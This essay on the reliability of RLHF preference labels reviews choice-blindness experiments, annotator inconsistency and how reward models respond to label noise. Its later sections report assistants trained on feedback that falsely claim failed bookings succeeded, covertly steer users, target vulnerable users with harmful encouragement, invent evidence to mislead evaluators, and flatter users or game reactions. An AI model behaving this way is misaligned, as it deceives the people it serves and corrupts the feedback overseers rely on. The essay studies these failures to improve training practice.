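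## Checking preference labels from people and from model judges

Annotators compare pairs of AI-written answers in quick succession and seldom have a personal stake in them, so one would expect them to miss swaps easily. Wu tested this with 50 people from Prolific, an online research panel. Each judged 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had already marked the better answer. After ten of the choices, participants saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for their reasons. Four of those ten pages showed the answer the participant had rejected. None of the pages had an A or B label or showed the other answer.

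Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Eleven people raised all the objections, and the other 39 objected to none of their four swaps. Wu calculated a margin of error of about four percentage points by treating the 200 swaps as independent. Because each person contributed four swaps, a margin of five or six points is more realistic.

The rate also depends on a coding rule that was stricter than the one in the 2005 face experiment. Two language models read each explanation and recorded a detection only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not selected this answer. Criticizing the answer did not count, so a puzzled participant who called it vague and unhelpful would have been counted as missing the swap. The two models agreed on every case, which shows that the rule is easy to apply, but it may still miss some people who noticed.

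### Where the explanations came from

Wu then had other language models sort the explanations by the answer whose content they matched, and checked the results by hand.

| Category | What the explanation contains | Number of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | A statement that this is not the selected answer | 18 (9%) |
| Recall | Details of the answer the participant chose | 69 (34.5%) |
| Accepted | Details of the swapped answer | 42 (21%) |
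| Generic | Praise that could fit either answer | 71 (35.5%) |

Wu's boxed example comes from the "accepted" group. The question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil, then received one saying that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised the second answer as "specific and accurate" because it mentioned the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

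Only 23% of the explanations after missed swaps clearly adopted the wrong answer in this way, while 38% described the answer the participant had actually chosen. Wu calls the second group the first evidence of implicit detection in a choice blindness experiment with text. A simpler explanation is that these participants had just read both answers, already knew why they preferred one, and wrote that down without reading the new page. Many of the Irish pension savers had apparently done the same. If so, the 69 explanations are honest and possibly accurate, and show only that people didn't check the new page.

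The split between the two groups is uncertain because both answers reply to the same question and often share content. A second set of models reviewed the "accepted" explanations, and 13 were reclassified, but Wu mentions no such review of the other groups. Sorting the explanations from ordinary trials in the same way would have shown how often an explanation of a real choice fits the rejected answer better.

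Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire after the task. Together with the 11 who had objected, they make up the 40% of participants who showed some awareness. Wu did not ask anyone to identify which answers had been swapped, so it is unclear whether these nine had noticed at the time. People could therefore have missed well under 91% of the swaps.

### What a missed swap means for the label

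In this experiment, the software recorded annotators' choices before the swap, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. Wu argues that annotators who notice a swap but keep quiet "produce the same corrupted training signal" as those who miss it, but neither group corrupted the recorded choices here. Wu acknowledges that in ordinary annotation people usually don't have to write reasons and often see both answers throughout.

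The result matters for developers who use written explanations to check labels. When annotators missed a swap, they wrote explanations about as long as those for their real choices and spent about as much time on them, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the label records what the annotator chose.

Choice blindness also matters when developers ask annotators to confirm their labels. If a software error reversed some labels and the developer later asked annotators to explain or approve each "preferred" answer, Wu's evidence suggests that few would object. Wu mentions a real software error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

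A missed swap might also mean that the annotator had no firm preference. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so many of the pairs were probably close. But an annotator with a firm preference can also miss a swap by not reading the page, and distinguishing these two cases requires a different test.

### Asking the same annotator again

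The direct way to check a preference label is to show the annotator the same pair later, without showing their earlier choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of their pairs again.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
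|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

A repeat rate of 68% does not mean that 32% of the labels are wrong. Suppose a person has a fixed preference and marks the wrong answer with probability *e*, independently each time. The two marks then agree with probability:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*²

This equals 68% when *e* is 20%, so four in five labels would match the person's real preference. The true error rate could be below 20%, because people could also answer "about the same," and a move from a preference to a tie counted as a change. But if someone has no preference between two answers, there is no real preference for the label to match.

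The difference between strong and slight preferences is too uncertain to rely on with so few pairs, but it fits other evidence. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer3, and held back one annotator's judgment at a time. When the remaining annotators agreed on the better answer, the strength of their preference predicted whether the held-back annotator agreed too. Recording strength takes little effort and helps show which labels a second check is likely to confirm.

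In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated ratings in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers also classified 44 inconsistent cases and judged that in 57% of them the annotator had no real opinion. Because they chose these cases for being inconsistent, the 57% cannot be used to estimate the share of all labels with no real opinion behind them.

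Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains scores for how harmful a request is. In 281 comparisons between differently worded requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Unstable scores do not necessarily produce unstable preference labels. A person who uses the scale inconsistently might score two answers at 40 and 60 one day and at 70 and 90 the next, but still prefer the same answer both times.

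Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and concluded that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments. Part of this difference may come from the scale. An annotator who scores nearly every request close to 100 will look both strict and consistent, because the scale leaves little room for the scores to differ.

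### Disagreement between annotators

Agreement between people varies widely across datasets, partly because researchers measure it differently. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites two of the figures below. The others are weighted kappas, which penalize large disagreements more than small ones. A weighted kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

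| Data | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Text summaries | Same answer preferred | 73–77% |
| HH-RLHF | Same answer preferred | 63% |
| MultiPref | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all annotations | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |

The last figure looks far better than the two above it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) attributes this to strict recruitment and quality control, but also to removing outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement. Removing disagreements raises agreement whether or not the remaining annotators are more reliable. A developer comparing datasets should ask for the figure from before filtering.

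Some of the disagreement may be legitimate. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those left out of the published HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in an answer contributed to 14% and 24%. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words and the other 53. People could reasonably prefer either length.

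Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than error. However, they inferred the causes from the answers, and a difference in length between two answers does not prove that annotators disagreed because of length. They also had no repeated judgments. If people repeat their own choice only 68% of the time, two people with identical tastes would also agree only about 68% of the time, which is within the range found between annotators. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different data, but it shows that disagreement alone does not prove a difference in taste. Better evidence comes from the pairs on which annotators had strong opposite preferences, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

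To distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each annotator, a developer needs several people to judge the same set of pairs, then judge it again later. If each annotator is consistent but they disagree with one another, their tastes or their readings of the instructions differ. A majority vote among more annotators would then hide the disagreement without resolving it. If annotators disagree with their own earlier judgments as much as with one another, averaging more judgments will help, provided they have some underlying preference.

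Broukhim and colleagues estimated how many people such averaging takes. About nine people rated each of 200 written answers from PRISM on a 100-point scale. Differences between the answers accounted for 24% of the variation in individual ratings, but 74% of the variation in averages over nine people. Part of the variation comes from some people scoring everything higher than others. This difference cancels out when one person compares two answers, so comparisons may need fewer people.

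How annotators read can also indicate a problem with their labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two answers. A platform could use these reading patterns to pick pairs for a second judgment.

### Wording and display

Wu cites work by Hatgis-Kessell and others as evidence that simple changes of wording or display shift annotators' preferences. The experiments concern routes on a map rather than AI-written text. In the latest version of the work, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) taught people a delivery game and had them compare pairs of routes. Some groups, of about 40 people each, also saw a number beside each route, either the points it earned or how far it fell short of the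 best possible play. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices moved clearly toward whichever measure they saw.

Changing the question had less effect. The researchers asked some people which route they preferred, others which had "better immediate outcomes," and others which reflected "better decision-making." Each group had nine people, and only the question about immediate outcomes shifted choices by a statistically significant amount. Even that shift may mean that people noticed the difference between the questions, not that their preferences were unstable, because a route can have the better immediate outcome and still reflect worse decisions.

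Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning is a fairer test. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the tasks were equivalent. The drop is modest, but a developer who uses only one version of the instructions would not see it.

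Broukhim and colleagues had one group read the answers and another listen to them. The two groups' average ratings favored the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts. Listening probably changed some preferences, since its effect varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain. But two separate groups of readers might also have disagreed often on close pairs, and the researchers did not make that comparison. Both groups also rated the second answer they encountered slightly higher. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no bias toward either position, so a developer should test for order effects on its own platform and randomize the order whatever the result.

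### Telling a model judge it chose the other answer

A model judge doesn't get bored or forget as human annotators do, but it can also go along with a false account of its choice. Wu gave 15 models 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Each model chose an answer and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that answer stronger. In a separate condition, Wu named the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.

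| Second message | Model's first reply contained | Share of trials in which the model went along |
|---|---|---|
| False account of its choice | Choice and reasons | At most 1.5% for nine models, 4.1–33.0% for six |
| False account of its choice | Choice only | Significantly higher for four of the 15 |
| Open pressure to change | Choice and reasons | Median of 91.4% across 13 models |

Removing the reasons raised the rate most in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%," which fits this model but not the group. Six models corrected the false account almost every time with or without their reasons, and one did better without them. The figure for open pressure excludes two models because a coding error mixed the false account into their messages.

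A model that defends the answer it had rejected may not have accepted the false claim about its earlier choice. In Wu's example, DeepSeek-V3 had preferred answer B for trying to turn the conversation toward practical steps. After the false message, it praised A as more direct and called B a confusing tangent. It may have treated the message as a request to argue for A, as a debating partner would. Asking it afterwards which answer it had originally chosen would help to show whether it had accepted the claim or was only arguing for A.

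The lower rates are also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini, itself one of the 15 models, classified the replies, and a second model disagreed with it on about 4% of them, which is as large as the smallest of the six elevated rates.

Wu reports that models went along more often when their first preference was weak. But Wu counts a preference as weak when it disagreed with the human label, which doesn't measure the model's confidence. A model can confidently disagree with an annotator, especially on pairs where people barely agree with each other.

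A model that gives way to pressure on these pairs is not always at fault, since the user may reasonably prefer the other answer. But models also give way when there is a right answer. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions and added an unsupported claim that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. The models switched to that option in 41.1% of the cases they had previously answered correctly, and in 12.5% when the claim was that a majority had picked it.

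### Why a transcript is a poor parallel to memory

Wu's human participants had to remember their choice because the page no longer showed it, while the models' choices were still in the conversation. To correct the false message, a model only had to compare "you preferred Response A" with its earlier "Choice: B." The closest human equivalent would be annotators who could see a written record of their choice, and few of them would miss a swap.

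The choice-only condition does not fix this, because the label stayed in view. Deleting the whole first reply would leave the model with no record of having chosen anything, so it could only judge the pair again and see whether it agreed. Neither setup matches the situation of a person after a swap, who has some memory of the choice, though it may be partial or wrong. The two experiments also deceived their subjects differently, since the people saw the wrong answer itself while the models received a false statement about a label. Comparing 91% for people with 1.5% for most of the models therefore does not show that models know their own preferences better.

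Replacing a model's recorded answer is closer to the swap in choice-blindness experiments. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then let it answer again after advice from a fictitious second model. In one test, they asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's first answer with the wrong number. The model abandoned this obvious error in 74.5% of trials and kept it in the rest. That average includes trials with different kinds of advice, which may have affected the result.

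In their main test, on the latitudes of cities, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. This difference disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. A false record could therefore influence a model judge because the judge treats the record as its own. The model also overreacted to opposing advice, which moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as was justified. These two tendencies would explain why many of Wu's models defended a choice they could see but gave it up under pressure.

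In routine labeling, nobody argues with the judge or misreports its choice, so it matters more whether the judge gives the same verdict twice and whether people share that verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* ran models five times on identical prompts and found high agreement between runs (kappa 0.89). Agreement fell to 0.39 under a setting that makes models' answers more random. *TaP* (2025) found that different models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. Models can also agree because they share a bias, so high agreement alone does not show that their labels are correct.

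*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how a judge can be consistent and still miss what users want. On pairs where users had a strong preference, a model judge picked the answer the user preferred 59.6% of the time. It favored answers that used personal information much more often than users did. Users' own inconsistency does not explain the low agreement, because their 73.9% repeat rate on strong preferences implies, by the formula above, that a perfect predictor could match about 85% of their labels.

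No one appears to have repeated Wu's test on newer models. The 15 models tested include GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and their rates are a poor guide to how the models a developer would use as judges today would behave. A repeat should add a condition in which the researchers edit the model's first reply to state the opposite choice, with matching reasons, and then ask the model to judge the pair again. Running the same pairs with the original reply and with no first reply would show how much the edited reply changes the model's judgment.

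## Judging whether preference data and user feedback can be used for training

Any set of preference labels contains some errors, and the harm they do in training depends on whether they favor one answer over the other. Errors that favor each answer equally often mostly cancel out over many labels, but when they all favor the same answer, collecting more labels only makes the wrong result look more certain.

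### How labels become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *x* is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and *r*(*x*, A) is the score of answer A. P is the probability that a person prefers A to B. The function σ converts a difference in scores, *z*, into a probability, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1.39 higher, people prefer it 80% of the time. The difference in scores is the log-odds of the preference, so 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 80/20.

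Nobody knows the scores in advance, so training adjusts them to fit the labels. For each label, it computes a loss, a number that it then tries to reduce:

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *w*) − *r*(*x*, *l*))

*L* is the loss, *w* is the answer the annotator preferred, *l* is the one they rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model scores A 1.39 higher than B. A label favoring A then produces a loss of 0.22 and pushes the scores slightly further apart, while a label favoring B produces a loss of 1.61 and pushes them closer together. If 80% of a large number of labels favor A, these pushes balance when the difference is 1.39.

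### Random errors and one-way errors

Now suppose that a random 20% of the labels flip, about the error rate implied by the small repeat-judgment study in the previous section. Of the 80% that favored A, four fifths still do, and a fifth of the other 20% now favor A by mistake. That makes 68% for A, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75. In general, if *p* is the true share preferring A, *f* is the share of labels that flip, and *p*′ is the share of labels favoring A afterwards, then:

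*p*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*f*)(*p* − ½)

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, every preference moves closer to an even split but stays on the same side of it, so the score differences shrink and the order stays the same. Because of the label errors, the developer needs nearly four times as many judgments of this pair to be equally sure that A is ahead.

Errors that all favor one option can reverse a result that a larger number of random errors would not. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer A to B, and an assistant steers a third of those 60 to B. This changes 20 labels, and B now leads 60 to 40. If a random third of all 100 labels had flipped instead, about 33 labels would have changed, but A would still lead by about 53 to 47.

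The 20 steered users may sincerely prefer B by the time they click, so their labels aren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. A reward model trained on these labels would predict clicks accurately. It would be wrong only about what people choose when nobody steers them, and the labels don't distinguish steered choices from unsteered ones.

Misclicks are probably close to random, but users' ratings at the end of a conversation are more likely to be biased in one direction, because the assistant they are rating has just had a chance to influence them.

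### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested the effect of random errors by training reward models on HH-RLHF with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels flipped. Wu used two architectures, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), trained each one several times at each flip rate, and tested the resulting models on 8,552 pairs whose labels had not been flipped.

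The main measure was the margin, the average amount by which a model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. From a fitted curve, Wu estimates that the margin halves when 16.3% of labels flip for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scored the preferred answer higher, barely moved at first. These are the figures for DeBERTa:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model disagreed with one trained on unflipped labels |
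|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check can miss a great deal of corruption in a reward model's training data. The last column supports this, since a model can lose less than a point of accuracy and still reverse its ranking of one pair in nine. Some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs.

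The halved margin does not necessarily mean that the reward model ranks answers worse, because the margin should shrink when labels agree less. By the formula above, the score difference should halve at a flip rate of about 22% for a pair that people split 80 to 20, and at 25% for a nearly even pair. The 32.6% figure is a rough estimate, because Wu tested no rates between 30% and 50%.

Even the 0% condition contained errors, because the flips were added to a dataset that already had some. Wu estimates the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10 to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If both groups erred equally often, the formula for repeated judgments in the previous section would give about 25%.

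In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 40% of pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu takes this as a warning, because people and models also give up weak preferences most easily. The result is surprising, because I would expect labels on close pairs to carry little information, and reversing the clearest labels to teach the model the opposite of what people want. I would want to see it repeated on another dataset before relying on it.

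Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models pick worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Wu then scored these picks with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. Picks from the model trained on unflipped labels scored 0.335 higher than random picks, while picks from the model trained with half the labels flipped scored practically no higher. Every corrupted model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

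The reference scorer was also a reward model, so this test measures agreement with the clean model, not whether people would like the answers. The result at 50% was almost guaranteed, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about preference. The highest score any scorer gives also rises with more candidates, even if the scores are random. The practical lesson still holds, because a developer who watches only the reward model's own scores will see improvement whether or not the answers get better.

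Wu's claim about length mixes two measures. Wu reports in the main text that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, but the 0.16 is an ordinary correlation and the 0.39 is a correlation between rankings. The appendix shows that the ordinary correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Noisy labels do seem to make reward models rely more on length, though not as simply as the main text suggests.

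### When the assistant shapes its own feedback

Wu's flips were random and came from outside the feedback loop. In deployment, by contrast, an assistant's answers influence the ratings used to train the next version, whose answers then influence the next ratings.

Suppose the gym member asks for a cancellation letter, but his assistant writes a suspension letter, and he gives it a thumbs-up without noticing. This alone doesn't teach the assistant to substitute, because he would probably have given the cancellation letter a thumbs-up too. A substitution that users miss isn't penalized, but training favors it only if it also gets more approval than the requested letter would, for example because a softer letter is more pleasant to read. Models sometimes soften a decision without being asked, as some did with the founder's email, so training would have something to reinforce. No one appears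 to have tested with real users whether training on their feedback makes these substitutions more common.

The closest experiment used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one scenario, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

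The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped making false claims, which users would eventually have discovered, but it began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users probably wouldn't notice this steering.

In a therapy scenario, 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to identify these users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An average rating would not have revealed the problem either, because 98% of users were getting good answers.

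These users were programmed to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often people give them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people as evaluators. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. In the other, it wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. The study compared models of about seven billion parameters before and after reward training.

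Depending on the setup, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although correctness hardly improved. With a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The share of wrong programs that evaluators approved also rose, by 18.3 percentage points.

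In the programming experiment, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code, so the result did not depend on human labels. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, but paid annotators also work under time pressure. With either kind of reward, the model got better at passing the check but not at the task.

### Two companies' experience with user ratings

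OpenAI's April 2025 update, described earlier, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Days later, it published a fuller account of why the release had gone ahead. The standard tests looked good, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the favorable signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

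OpenAI used user ratings both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. Its trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other things, so they were likely to favor a model trained to earn thumbs-ups. OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward based on these ratings, because the company combined it with other changes, including changes to memory. OpenAI believes that the new reward and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

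Meta isolated the effect of training on user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would get a Love reaction (a heart). Users give one to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this reward had, and gave each at least a million real prompts.

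| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over to a user who hadn't finished. (The paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained, but the helpfulness score, which comes from another reward model, fell.)

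The same predictor worked very well for a different purpose, comparing models. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts once real users had the new version. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. A user signal can therefore be good for comparing models as long as developers haven't trained the models on it. After such training, the predictor may still predict the rate of hearts, but that rate no longer means the same thing.

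Even without such training, immediate approval can be misleading. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated analysis to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare; the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them, with remarks like "it wasn't me," and a rating given when the draft appeared could not have captured that regret.

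This evidence is observational. The people who rate conversations choose to do so, and some may simply want to be told what to do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants, if anything, preferred the ordinary chatbot to one made deliberately more sycophantic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply liked flattery.

### How training enlarges a small lean

Labels that lean only slightly can still produce an assistant that leans heavily. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for a model trained to increase its reward without straying too far from where it began:

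π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability after training. The number β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores, *r* is the score as before, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original model agrees with him 20% of the time and corrects him 80% of the time. Raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40, which gives agreeing answers a score 0.41 higher than corrections. If all agreeing answers have the same score and all corrections have the same score, the trained model agrees 27% of the time with β at 1 and 65% with β at 5. With β at 10, it agrees 94% of the time, even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

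The formula also shows why random flips are less serious. Only the product of β and the score matters, so if random flips halved every score difference, a developer could get the same assistant back by doubling β, whereas no setting of β can correct a score that is higher for the wrong answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the others. Training with the same reward model can thus make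 an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. Because the model was told whether to agree or correct, the percentages may not hold for answers it would give naturally.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that rewards for sycophantic answers will be higher when the person who wrote the prompt also rates them, because that person may share any mistaken belief in the prompt. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are especially prone to this bias, since users always rate replies to their own messages.

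*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing preference labels slightly favor agreeable answers, by an amount that varies between datasets. A model graded how agreeable the answers in three datasets were. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers to its own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

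The most informative cases are those in which the user is wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The large gap in Chatbot Arena is consistent with people judging answers more leniently when those answers support their own view. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

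Most sycophancy may not come from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models, of three to eight billion parameters, after each stage of training. After training on example answers, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

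These results are good evidence that preference labels don't cause all of the effect, at least in small models. However, many of the example answers were written by larger models that had been through preference training, so some of the effect could still come from preference labels indirectly. The results also don't contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose formula predicts growth only where the reward favors agreement.

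### Averaging, correction and checkable outcomes

The best argument for using preference data anyway is that developers know how to handle noise. They can collect more judgments per pair, since random errors average out. Wu cites earlier work in which reward models tolerated random flips of up to 30 or 40% of labels.

Developers can also correct for noise during training, with what researchers call noise-robust losses. In the simplest version, the developer estimates the flip rate *f* and works backward from the labels to the true preference:

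*p* = (*p*′ − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

If 68% of labels favor A and 20% of labels were flipped at random, the share favoring A before the flips was (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.48 / 0.6, or 80%. Developers can build the same correction into the training loss by setting the probability that a label is wrong to 20%, so that a surprising label changes the scores less.

The correction works only if the errors match its assumptions. Take the users who preferred A by 60 to 40 before the assistant steered a third of A's supporters to B. A developer who sees 40% for A and corrects for a random flip rate of one third gets 20%, which is further from the truth than the raw labels. If the developer knew that the errors went only from A to B, they could divide 40% by two thirds and recover the 60%. But they can't learn this from the labels alone and need outside evidence, such as an experiment that randomly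 assigns some users to a neutral assistant. Wu makes a similar objection to noise-robust methods, which assume that the pattern of errors is identifiable.

Feedback based on checkable outcomes doesn't need a rater. A program can run the code a model wrote, or check whether a flight booking exists, which would have immediately exposed the false claims in the booking scenario. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a check rewards bad answers, it is badly specified, and a developer can fix it more easily than they can change people's preference for being agreed with.

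An incomplete check brings back the old problem, as Wen and colleagues' two simple tests did. Training on checkable tasks can also affect behavior that the checks don't cover. In OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during the stage that used verifiable rewards. The researchers don't establish why. Many requests to an assistant, such as for advice on whether to leave a gym, have no outcome that a program can verify.

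### Which feedback suits which use

| Feedback | Good uses | Poor uses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by annotators, repeated on a sample | Training on clarity, tone and other qualities a reader can judge on the page | Training on correctness that annotators have no time to check |
| Thumbs-up and similar reactions | Comparing versions that nobody has trained on them | A heavily weighted reward, or approving a model trained on the same signal |
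| Thumbs-down and complaints | Finding failures to investigate | Treating their absence as proof that users got what they asked for |
| What users do later, such as reversing a decision | Testing whether immediate approval lasts | Quick updates, or cases where the assistant may have changed what the user wants |
| Checkable outcomes | Training an assistant to carry out instructions | Deciding whether the user's instruction reflected what he wanted |
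| A model judge's verdicts | Screening large amounts of data for obvious faults | The only defense against subtle steering |

These uses can be combined. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several user behaviors over several time spans instead of a single reaction, which helps developers see when training is exploiting one of those behaviors. However, later behavior is harder to learn from. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, are difficult to predict from individual replies.

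If a developer trains on user ratings, it should keep at least one measure of success out of training, and that measure should be of a different kind from the ratings. A second reward model trained on the same ratings would have the same bias. Raising the weight on the ratings in steps, as Meta did, also shows which other qualities of the assistant get worse as its ratings improve.

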